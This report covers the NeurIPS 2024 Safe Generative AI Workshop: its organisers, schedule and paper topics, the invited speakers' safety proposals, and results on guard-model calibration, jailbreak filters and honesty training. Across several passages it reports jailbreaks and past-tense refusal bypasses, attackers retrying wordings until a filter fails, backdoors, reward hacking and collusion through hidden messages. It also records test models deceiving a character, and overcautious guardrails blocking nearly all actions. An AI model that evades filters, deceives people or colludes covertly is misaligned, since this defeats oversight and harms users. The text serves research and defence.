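# The Safe Generative AI Workshop at NeurIPS 2024

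## What the workshop was and how the day was organised

The Safe Generative AI Workshop (SafeGenAI) was a one-day meeting about the safety of AI systems that produce text, images and other data. It took place on Sunday 15 December 2024 in Vancouver, Canada, at the end of that year's Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest annual gatherings in machine learning. The four invited speakers in the morning were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; the physicist Max Tegmark; the roboticist Chelsea Finn; and Dawn Song, who works on computer security. In the afternoon, researchers gave nine ten-minute talks on their own papers, and a poster session followed. The NeurIPS programme lists 171 papers under the workshop.

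NeurIPS workshops come after the main conference, and each has its own organisers, invited speakers and lightly reviewed papers. The workshop chairs that year, Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), described the workshops in *NeurIPS 2024 Call for Post-Conference Workshops* as an informal venue for discussing "work in progress and future directions". They expected each workshop to run in person for seven to nine hours, with a broadcast for people at home. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops*, reported 204 proposals for 56 places, one of which went to Safe Generative AI. Reviewers scored the proposals, and the chairs then balanced research areas against one another. This made it harder to get a place in crowded areas such as large language models, where the chairs said they had turned away strong proposals.

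### Generative models, alignment and agents

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples and then produces new ones that resemble them. The most familiar kind is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT. An LLM is trained on enormous amounts of text, and its internal numbers are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, from the ones before. To write, it predicts a fragment, adds it to the text and predicts again. Diffusion models, the usual tool for AI images in 2024, learn to remove random noise from pictures. They can then turn pure noise into a new picture, step by step. Vision-language models take in images as well as text.

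That basic training does not make a model helpful or harmless. Text from the internet includes insults, falsehoods and instructions for doing damage, and a model that predicts such text well can also write it. So developers train the model further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the sort of answer they prefer. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Both are attempts at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Alignment problems range from a chatbot insulting a customer to a hypothetical, far more capable system pursuing a goal its makers never chose.

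An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions towards a goal, rather than only answering questions. For example, an agent can book a flight and charge it to a credit card. This makes alignment failures more serious, because a person can ignore a bad answer, but a bad action may already have happened by the time anyone checks.

### The organisers and their stated purpose

*Safe Generative AI* (Liu, Pan and colleagues), the workshop's entry in the NeurIPS programme, lists eight organisers: Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio, Bonaventure Dossou, Yilun Du, Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu and Dinghuai Zhang. The entry gives no affiliations, but at least two organisers belonged to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Mila (2024) described Dossou that year as a PhD student there and at McGill University. Lummis (2024), in *GSAI Seminar November 2024*, introduced Yoshua Bengio as Mila's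 scientific director and a full professor at the University of Montreal.

The organisers of the Safe Generative AI Workshop (2024) began its home page by saying that many AI researchers believe advanced AI could put human society at risk, "especially if these systems become smarter than humans". (Researchers often call such systems artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.) They added that generative models, the workshop's subject, had been the main force behind advanced AI for the past two years.

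After that the text comes down to earth. The organisers listed seven "key concerns":

- harmful or biased content
- adversarial attacks, meaning inputs that somebody designs to make a model misbehave
- privacy and security
- bias and fairness
- the ethics of deploying generative AI
- poor performance on inputs unlike the training data
- overconfidence in the reliability of what models produce

All of these problems could occur with a model on sale in 2024. None requires a system smarter than humans, and none involves a system deceiving its overseers or escaping their control. The last two are also relevant to very capable systems, which could do serious harm in unfamiliar circumstances or because people trusted them too much. But the organisers did not make that connection, and the words "alignment" and "agent" do not appear on the home page.

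Liu and his co-organisers left the sentence about smarter-than-human systems out of the version they wrote for the NeurIPS programme. They began instead with products, namely ChatGPT, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They then justified the workshop by saying that there had been none on the topic in the past two years. This is true only if "the topic" is read narrowly. NeurIPS (2024) lists among that year's workshops the third meeting of a series on adversarial machine learning, which had also run in 2022 and 2023, and attacks on models were the biggest single subject among the papers at SafeGenAI.

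### The call for papers

The first seven of the ten topics in the Safe Generative AI Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2024) repeat the seven concerns on the home page word for word. The other three are the robustness and reliability of generative models, evaluation, and "safe exploration", for example in scientific discovery. In reinforcement learning, exploration means that a system learns by trying things out, and safe exploration means doing so without trying anything disastrous. Alignment again has no heading of its own. Liu (2024) described the workshop's scope more broadly in a post to a public mailing list, headed *Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, which invited safety work on RLHF, reinforcement learning and multimodal models. Researchers with an alignment paper therefore had reason to think it would be welcome.

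Papers had to be four to eight pages long, excluding references and appendices. Review was double-blind, so authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. The workshop was non-archival, so it published no formal proceedings and authors could later submit the same paper to a conference or journal. The organisers welcomed papers under review elsewhere, including at ICLR 2025, another large machine learning conference, but excluded papers that another venue had already accepted.

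The call set a submission deadline of 2 October (Liu's post gave 4 October) and promised decisions on 9 October, so reviewers had at most a week to read at least the 171 papers the organisers later accepted. The decision date was also later than 30 September, which Han and colleagues had made the conference's mandatory date for decisions. The organisers did label their dates tentative and may have had an extension. Even so, acceptance after such a short review mostly means that somebody found the paper relevant and saw nothing badly wrong with it on a quick read. Neither the call nor the programme gives the number of submissions, so the rejection rate is unclear.

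The organisers also promised one to three best paper awards, but it is uncertain whether they gave any. The NeurIPS entry distinguishes the nine papers with talks from the rest, but neither it nor the workshop's home page lists a prizewinner.

### The schedule

The four invited talks ran back to back from 9:00 to 11:40, forty minutes each, in the order Bengio, Tegmark, Finn, Song. Liu and colleagues published no titles or abstracts for them. Only Bengio's slot has a description, "Opening remarks", although it was as long as the others. A conference rule may explain the wording. NeurIPS (2025), in its guidelines for the following year's workshops, forbade organisers to give talks at their own workshop and allowed them only to introduce it briefly or moderate a panel. If the same rule applied in 2024, forty minutes was long for a brief introduction.

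After lunch, the nine contributed talks ran back to back from 1:30 to 3:00. None had a workshop organiser among its authors. The first presented a method for detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and that appear only when a particular trigger is present. Three talks dealt with guard models and similar filters, which are separate systems that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. One of these was about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Another talk examined how a speaker's ethnicity affects hate speech classification, and another how fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) affects toxicity. The remaining three covered text generation under constraints, honesty in AI agents, and whether refusal training still works when a user puts a harmful request in the past tense.

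The day ended with a poster session from 3:00 to 5:00. A visitor to all 171 posters would have had about 42 seconds for each. Excluding lunch, the programme came to six hours and ten minutes, less than the seven to nine hours the NeurIPS chairs had asked for.

### What the papers were about

The programme has 180 entries for 171 papers, because the nine papers with talks are listed both as talks and as posters. The groups below are based on the papers' titles. Some papers could fit in two groups, so the counts may be off by a few.

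| Subject | Papers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on models and defences against them | 45 | 26% |
| Privacy, memorisation, copyright and unlearning | 36 | 21% |
| Hallucination, uncertainty and reliability | 24 | 14% |
| Bias and toxicity | 20 | 12% |
| Alignment, steering and deception | 17 | 10% |
| Watermarks and detection of AI-made content | 9 | 5% |
| Other | 20 | 12% |

The top four groups correspond closely to items on the organisers' list of concerns, and together they hold 125 papers, nearly three quarters of the total. Much of the largest group is about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Eight titles contain the word in some form. The most common subject in the second group is unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data without retraining it from scratch. Thirteen titles mention it,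 and several of those papers are about recovering the supposedly forgotten material. The same group includes a poster by Joshua Freeman and colleagues on memorisation and copyright in leading models, which uses the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI as its case. The third group includes work on hallucination, the field's word for a model confidently making things up.

The papers that most closely match the opening sentence of the workshop's home page are among the 17 on alignment, steering and deception. Leo McKee-Reid and colleagues had a poster on how honest models can slip into reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Yohan Mathew and colleagues studied how language models can collude through messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Outside this group, Samuel Brown and colleagues proposed a benchmark for how well AI agents can improve other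 agents, which is relevant to AI that speeds up its own development. Posters like these were few. Only five of the 171 titles contain the word "agent", and one of those papers is about self-driving cars.

The table counts accepted papers, and a call for papers influences what people submit. This call's topic list was made up almost entirely of present-day harms, so it would be expected to draw many papers about them. The table therefore isn't a survey of what safety researchers in general were worried about in late 2024.

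Invited speakers and organisers also co-authored posters. Song co-authored two, one on watermarks for AI-made images and one on whether editing a language model can inject harm. Bengio also co-authored two, including one with David Williams-King and colleagues on what safety training could learn from cybersecurity. Wu co-authored one on the safe control of physical systems.

### Panels and recordings

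The published schedule includes no panel discussion, and the only time it sets aside for discussion is the poster session. This is a little surprising, since NeurIPS (2023) had made the opportunity for discussion one of its criteria for choosing workshops the year before. The call for papers mentions only posters and short talks, and the home page refers to "collaboration and discussion" without specifying a form. Neither indicates that the organisers planned a panel and dropped it.

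Other workshops that weekend did have panels, so it is easy to mix them up. Bengio was due to sit on one at a workshop on socially responsible language modelling, according to the programme in SoLaR's *List of accepted papers*. NeurIPS's *Panel Discussion and Reflection* is the entry for another, at a workshop on trustworthy agents. That panel began at 4:00 on the same Sunday, while the SafeGenAI posters were still up.

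All thirteen talks, four invited and nine contributed, have a link to a video by SlidesLive, a company that records academic conferences, but the posters do not. The videos do not seem to be public, because a second copy of Liu, Pan and colleagues' *Safe Generative AI* has a notice to register and log in where the videos should be, and no open copy has turned up elsewhere. SlidesLive may still open them, as it has opened recordings of later NeurIPS workshops, including the one in *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI*. For now, people who did not attend and have no conference login must work out the invited speakers' views from what those speakers wrote and said elsewhere in the same months.

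## What the four invited speakers argued

The recordings of the four talks are closed, and no transcript, slides or attendee's notes have been found. But Bengio, Tegmark and Song all spoke and published on safety around the time of the workshop, so their positions are fairly easy to establish.

### Bengio: putting a limit on the risk of harm

The abstract of an online seminar by Bengio, scheduled for 14 November 2024 and circulated by Lummis, describes a "Bayesian oracle", a system trained only to estimate the probability of an answer, given a question and the data. Its appeal is that it has no goal of its own. According to the abstract, somebody could still turn the oracle into an agent by asking which actions would achieve a goal and then carrying them out. Even a perfect oracle could also mislead people if the true explanation of the data was "a minority voice" among the explanations it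 considered.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses the minority problem by imagining a committee of wise people who each have a theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member who is right may lose the vote. The safest policy is to listen to whoever predicts the most harm, but then one member with an implausible theory can block every action. So the committee should weight each theory by its plausibility. In Bayesian statistics that weight is the posterior, which combines how likely the theory seemed at the start (its prior) with how well it has predicted the data since.

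The simpler of the paper's two rules multiplies each theory's posterior probability by the probability of harm under that theory. The harm probability from the theory with the largest product is then treated as an upper limit on the real one, and the action is blocked if that limit is too high.

Suppose an agent proposes to open a valve in a chemical plant, and three theories of the plant are still in play. (The numbers are invented.)

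| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |

Theory C has the largest product, so the limit is 90%. The weighted average of the three is 3.5%. An operator who tolerates risks of up to 5% would open the valve if they used the average, but keep it shut if they followed the cautious rule.

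The rule should work because, with enough data, the true theory ends up with the highest posterior. Any theory that beats it on the product must then have a higher probability of harm to make up for its lower posterior, so the limit can't be too low. This argument assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start with a prior above zero, that the theories are all distinct, that the observations are independent draws from a source that never changes, and that the system calculates the posteriors correctly. The theorem guarantees that some amount of data is enough, but it gives no way to tell when you have it.

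If C's posterior were 0.017 instead of 0.02, its product would fall to 0.0153, B's would be the largest, and the limit would drop from 90% to 20%. If C were still true, the valve would be far more dangerous than the limit implied. The theorem would still be correct, because there would not yet have been enough data.

An agent's choices change what it observes, so the assumption of independent observations is also unrealistic. The paper's second rule drops that assumption. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest harm probability among the remaining theories. In the valve example, an α of 0.02 or less keeps all three theories and gives a limit of 90%. Between 0.02 and about 0.082, C drops out and the limit is 20%. Above that, only A remains and the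 limit is 0.1%.

However, α must be smaller than the true theory's prior multiplied by the chance of failure the operator will accept. If the three theories began as equally likely and the operator wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.017, so C stays in and the valve stays shut. To exclude C, the operator would have to accept less than 94% confidence. With millions of theories instead of three, the true one might have a tiny prior. α would then have to be even smaller, and the guardrail would have to account for some very odd theories.

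Overcaution also showed up in the paper's experiment. Bengio and colleagues simulated an agent choosing repeatedly among ten options, with rewards that depended on a hidden pattern. A reward above a threshold made the game "explode", to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. The first rule, whose assumptions did not hold here, and the second rule with a small α both blocked almost everything, which led to few explosions but little reward. With α near 1, the second rule blocked almost nothing and the agent often caused explosions. With values in between, it performed about as well as the plain weighted average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. This is weak evidence for the practical value of the rules, especially as the game had only 1,024 possible hidden patterns and the real world has many more.

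The paper lists most of these problems as open, including overcaution, the difficulty of calculating posteriors, and the danger that an agent will learn to exploit errors in a neural network that estimates the risk. Another difficulty is that "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well until somebody tampers with the records, so no amount of accurate records can distinguish the two theories. A small α at least keeps both under consideration, so a system that counts tampering as harm could avoid tampering even the first time.

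### From the oracle to Scientist AI

In 2025 Bengio built the idea into a broader proposal called Scientist AI. IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, announced a lecture by Bengio on 15 April on whether Scientist AI could offer a safer path than superintelligent agents. A paper with the same title as the lecture, which Bengio and colleagues had released that February, describes a world model that produces theories to explain the data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are meant to track their uncertainty. Bengio argues that causing harm deliberately takes both ability and intention, and that future systems will have the ability, so he wants to build one without intentions.

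A Scientist AI could help human researchers directly. It could also act as a guardrail on someone else's agent by estimating the risk of each action before the agent takes it. The rules in the 2024 paper were made for this second use. *Videos from NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* lists a talk by Bengio with "epistemically cautious AI" in its title.

LawZero, an organisation with Bengio as co-president and scientific director, now supports this work. But a conference programme entry, *AI at a Defining Moment*, still said only that Scientist AI "may offer a promising technical path forward". It is unclear how close LawZero had come to building a Scientist AI by late 2026. A system that only answers questions also does not resolve the first concern in the abstract, since its owner can always ask it for a plan.

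### Tegmark: proof instead of testing

At a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024, Tegmark said that whoever got AGI first would lose control of it, as reported in Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*. As a technical alternative, he favours guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Bengio and Tegmark are among its 17 authors.

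A guaranteed safe system needs a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and the world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification, or at least that its probability of failing to do so is below some limit. For a self-driving car, the specification might be a maximum rate of collisions with pedestrians, and the world model would cover brakes, road surfaces and how people step off kerbs.

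Even thorough testing can find failures but can't show that none are left, and a deceptive system might behave well only when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and that users got round its safety measures within a day of release.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk of 9 December 2023, Tegmark (2023) described the goal in stronger terms, saying that causing harm should be physically impossible, even for a superintelligent adversary. People couldn't read the proofs this would take, but they wouldn't need to, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a proof checker can fit in 350 lines of Python. As a toy example, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracted the method it had learned as ordinary code, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly.

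### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm, unlike addition, is hard to define exactly. Specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would require a detailed model of everything that might follow from the advice. Specifying that it must never give advice it believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read its beliefs. A measurable proxy for harm may work well until a powerful system starts optimising against it, after which the proxy no longer tracks actual harm. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because many different sets of preferences can fit the same data.

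"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes a gradual approach, ranking specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans want in every context. Engineers already write narrow specifications for drones and medical devices. The approach is sensible for drones but helps much less with a general-purpose assistant, the kind of system that worries Tegmark.

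The other objection is that the physical world is too complicated to model. The first of three replies from Dalrymple and colleagues is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. That's true, but the more uncertain the model is, the weaker the safety guarantee. By their formula, if the model has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps assures safety with a probability of only about 37%.

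Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that can be modelled accurately. This doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route. Third, they argue that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model just makes them explicit. This is the best of the three replies. It shows that guaranteed safety is no worse off than other strategies in this respect, though it doesn't show that a guarantee is achievable.

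Other researchers had doubts at the time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticised formal verification, which means proving properties of programs, at a meeting in October 2024 (*Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*).

### How good AI has become at proofs

The verifier is the part of the programme that has clearly advanced. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, on 30 November 2025, Tegmark (2025) proposed using the most powerful neural networks to write ordinary software, along with proofs that it does what it should, instead of deploying the networks themselves. In this approach, which Tegmark calls "vericoding", a human writes the formal specification and the AI writes both the program and the proof. Tegmark's group was applying verification to the messaging app Signal.

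Tegmark reported that AI could now prove existing programs correct 96% of the time, up from 68% a year earlier. For vericoding, the success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, three languages for which proof-checking tools exist. The figures come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The 96% and the vericoding rates count a task as solved if any one of several models solved it. The 68% came from a single model, so it is fairer to compare it with the 89% that the best single model achieved in 2025. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the vericoding successes by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations.

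The rates fell again on harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (2026), released in February, tested models on classical algorithms and counted a program only if it also did what the task required.

| Vericoding test | Dafny | Rust | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bursuc and colleagues, any model | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
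| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

These numbers looked outdated by October 2026. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the specifications and finished programs for 1,007 competition problems, and it proved every program correct. The median proof cost $1.20. The best score reported with the benchmark earlier that year was 13.95%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the new one used Lean and allowed repeated attempts, while the old one used a different proof tool and a single attempt. But Serbanuta and colleagues, who make the Lean-based verifier, also ran Opus 5.5 under the benchmark's original protocol on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It failed on only one, so proving programs of this size correct looks close to a solved problem.

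On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a plain description 92% of the time, but a correct formal specification only 48% of the time. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another team's system and found that the checker accepted 99.1% of its programs on one set of tasks, although 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the output should be. In their own, stricter system, 11% of verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. They caution that a bad specification isn't the only possible reason for such a failure.

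Progress since 2024 supports Tegmark's position on proofs and the critics' position on specifications. That progress was on short programming puzzles with clear right answers, and a requirement like "do not harm anyone" is much harder to specify.

### Song: attackers and evidence

Song, who comes from computer security, spoke at the same event as Tegmark in December 2023. *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* (Song, 2023) urged researchers to plan for "the presence of attackers", who have always followed new technology closely.

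A filter's average failure rate is a poor measure of safety against attackers, because they search for the failures. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. That is pretty good for ordinary users who stumble into trouble, but someone who tries 500 different wordings has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts are independent. The incentive to search also grows as AI systems control more things of value.

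Song's approach to policy is less combative. In October 2024, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024*, Song argued for a "sociotechnical approach" to responsible AI development, one that deals with institutions and people as well as software. That year Song also co-wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* with Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and others. They worried that researchers disagreed so much about AI's risks that governments might pass useless or harmful laws. They called for more research into the risks, more openness from developers, monitoring for harm after release, and better defences. They also wanted governments to agree in advance how to respond if particular capabilities or harms appeared.

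Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agreed that evidence is valuable, but argued that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and the companies that governments would be regulating hold much of the evidence about AI. They proposed that governments first seek information, through rules that make developers investigate and disclose risks.

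This criticism has merit, but it applies more to the slogan than to the proposal. Song's co-authors also wanted transparency, and agreeing on a plan in advance partly guards against delay. The remaining disagreement is about harms that give no warning. If the first clear evidence of a danger is a catastrophe, a policy that waits for evidence will be too late, however good the plan is. Song's own field has a milder version of this problem, since defenders often learn about an attack from its first victims.

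### Finn: robots and preferences

Nothing is known about the content of Finn's talk. Finn was then a founder of Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that had released π0, a general-purpose model for controlling robots, in October 2024. Finn had also co-written the 2023 paper on direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF.

### Where the positions conflict

Bengio and Tegmark agree that people should not build autonomous AGI until they know how to control it. According to an attendee's notes on a 2025 safety conference, published by SCTY, Bengio argued for "tool AI", tightly constrained systems that help people. Tegmark has made much the same case. They differ over what counts as a guarantee. Bengio would accept a probability of harm that a neural network estimates while the system is running, even though what counts as harm is itself uncertain. Tegmark would rather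 keep the neural network out of the deployed system and rely on proofs. The guaranteed safe AI paper allows both approaches. Bengio's fails if the risk estimate is wrong, while Tegmark's fails if the specification or the model of the world is wrong.

Song's point about attackers supports both Tegmark and Bengio. Tegmark cited it in the December 2023 talk as a reason why trying to prevent harm is not enough, and Bengio and colleagues list attacks on the risk estimator among their unsolved problems. Song also co-wrote Verina, a set of programming tasks with formal specifications that Bursuc and colleagues used in their vericoding benchmark.

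The sharpest conflict is over the burden of proof in policy. Tegmark said in 2023 that AGI without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without data on its side effects. Under that rule, a developer could not release a system without first showing that it is safe. Under the evidence-based approach, governments mostly act once somebody has shown a risk, so a system whose risks are unknown would usually be released. A plan agreed in advance could narrow the gap by applying Tegmark's requirement to systems that reach a certain level of capability. The two sides would still have to agree on that level, and on what to do about a system that nobody knows how to measure.

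## The nine contributed talks and their results

Most of the nine afternoon talks measured how well a particular safeguard worked on models from 2024 or slightly earlier. Only one provided a mathematical guarantee, which the guaranteed safe AI approach requires. The guarantee was that a model would not use the words on a list.

### How far to trust a filter's confidence

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, the last scheduled talk, reported that refusal training generalised poorly to reworded requests. This is a good reason to add a guard model as a second defence.

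Guard models produce a probability along with each label. An operator could use it to block the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to a person, but only if the probability is reliable. The usual test is the expected calibration error. It sorts the labels into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of labels that are right, and averages the gaps:

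ECE = Σ (labels in bin ÷ all labels) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a guard model labels 100 prompts (the numbers here are invented). On 80, its confidence averages 95%, but only 60 of those labels, or 75%, are right, so the gap is 20 points. On the other 20, its confidence averages 65% and 11 labels, or 55%, are right, a gap of 10 points. The calibration error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18%.

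Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured calibration error for nine openly available guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for responses (MD-Judge). Calibration usually counts as poor when the error is above 10%. Error also varied widely between datasets. Meta's original Llama Guard had an error of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. The models were usually overconfident, and several gave most of their labels a confidence above 90%.

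WildGuard's result on jailbreak prompts was odder, with an F1 score of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%. F1 combines recall, the share of unsafe prompts that a filter catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are justified. With an F1 that high, at most about 13% of the labels can be wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong labels. So if both figures are correct, most of the error came from WildGuard being unsure about labels that were right. An operator who sent the cases it was unsure about to human reviewers would have given them many attacks that the filter had already caught.

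Liu, Huang and colleagues tested three calibration methods that need no retraining. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which can reduce overconfidence without changing any label. Contextual calibration corrects for the model's bias on a blank input, and batch calibration estimates that bias from a batch of unlabelled examples. Contextual calibration helped most models on prompts, but it raised WildGuard's error from 14.4% to 24.1%. Temperature scaling worked better on responses, though all three methods made MD-Judge worse. None of the methods brought any model's average error below 10%.

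In a further test, Llama Guard 3 rated blank responses, which can't be harmful. It gave them an average probability of being safe of only 16.4% when the prompt was unsafe, compared with 62.9% when the prompt was safe. The model was evidently classifying the prompt when it should have been classifying the response.

### Cheap filters and expensive ones

A filter runs on every request, so the amount of computation it needs matters. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) at IBM Research compared 15 defences against jailbreaks. They trained four simple classifiers themselves: three small language models (BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2) and a random forest, an older method that here classified prompts only by which words they contained. The other defences came from outside the study and included Llama Guard 2 and IBM's own Granite Guardian.

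| Defence | F1, main test set | F1, new datasets | Recall, new datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 classifier | 0.92 | 0.72 | 76% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 0.97 | 0.67 | 91% |
| BERT classifier | 0.94 | 0.58 | 75% |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.57 | 40% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 94% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 50% |

The main test set came from the same sources as the classifiers' training data, so their scores on it are inflated. Every score fell on new datasets, partly because attacks made up only 3.5% of the new data, compared with 16% of the main test set. When attacks are rarer, the same false alarm rate lowers precision more. DeBERTa's recall fell only from 96% to 91%, but its false alarm rate, estimated from its recall and precision, rose from about 0.4% of harmless prompts to 2.9%.

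The three small language models still had the best F1 scores of the six on new data, and they take up around half a gigabyte of memory or less, compared with 26 gigabytes for the largest model tested. Zizzo and colleagues say this could be because the public datasets cover the variety of real attacks, in which case a small classifier is good enough, or because large guard models generalise better but the datasets are too poor to show it. The study can't settle this because its new data held only 376 malicious prompts, all from existing collections, and an attacker of the kind Song described would keep searching for something that wasn't in any collection.

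*GuardFormer*, the talk by James O'Neill and colleagues, also aimed at efficiency, using what its subtitle calls "guardrail instruction pretraining". Later evidence on small filters is mixed, though they seem to do well when the job is narrow. *Fence* (2026) describes small guard models trained on synthetic examples. In a financial firm's internal tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) and off-topic questions, they were cheaper and more accurate than guardrails built on large models. General-purpose filters have lost more performance when made smaller. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that the version of Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 77.3 on one test set, while the version with 1 billion scored 49.6.

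The main advance since the workshop has been to make guard models reason before they decide. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained one on 127,000 examples with written reasoning steps. Their 8-billion-parameter version beat Llama Guard 3 of the same size by 20.84% in F1, averaged over 13 benchmarks. But writing out the reasoning takes time, which is a problem for a model that has to run on every message. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) proposes starting training with written reasoning and gradually moving it into the model's internal states, so that each decision takes a fixed amount of computation.

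Guardrails still performed unevenly across datasets after 2024. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 guardrails in eight domains and found that each was strong in some domains and weak in others. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had F1 scores from 28.3 to 80.2, depending on the category. A better F1 score also doesn't imply better calibration, as WildGuard's results on jailbreaks showed.

### Training a model not to deceive

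A filter sees only text, so it won't notice a polite lie. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, tried to make the model itself more honest. The group, at the company AE Studio, borrowed its idea from neuroscience, where studies have found that unusually altruistic people respond to other people's distress with brain activity closer to their response to their own. The training tries to produce a similar overlap in a language model:

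1. Write two prompts that differ only in whom they are about. In one, "you" plan to steal an item and have to suggest a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, at one chosen layer.
3. Calculate the mean squared difference between the two sets of activations, L = (1/n) Σ (self_i − other_i)².
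4. Adjust the model slightly to make L smaller, and repeat with other pairs.

The formula has no term for honesty. The hope is that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it processes Bob's question as it would its own, it will answer him honestly. But a model that misled both itself and Bob would satisfy the formula equally well. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that self-deception could undermine the method, but point out that a model with false beliefs would probably perform worse.

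In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob, and both want the same expensive object. Bob asks which room it is in. Sending Bob to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers tested each trained model on 250 versions of this story, with rooms and objects absent from the training prompts, and repeated the training five times. They also tried asking the untrained model to be honest.

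| Deceptive answers | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 27B | CalmeRys 78B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 73.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Before training, asked to be honest | 73.2% | 100% | 100% |
| After training | 17.3% | 9.4% | 2.7% |
| After training, treasure hunt story | 99.7% | 0% | 0% |
| After training, escape room story | 59.2% | 6.6% | 0.5% |

These are big drops, but the burglar test is very close to the training prompts, so a model could pass it by learning to name the valuable object's room whenever somebody asks about rooms. The two other stories are more informative because the training did not target them. The larger models did well on both, while Mistral deceived almost every time in the treasure hunt.

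The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. In one test, Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, and the model was asked where Bob believed it was. Two models stayed at 100% accuracy, and CalmeRys dropped to 95.2%. The two larger models also lost a little general ability. Gemma's score on a ten-point conversation benchmark, for example, fell from 8.81 to 8.40.

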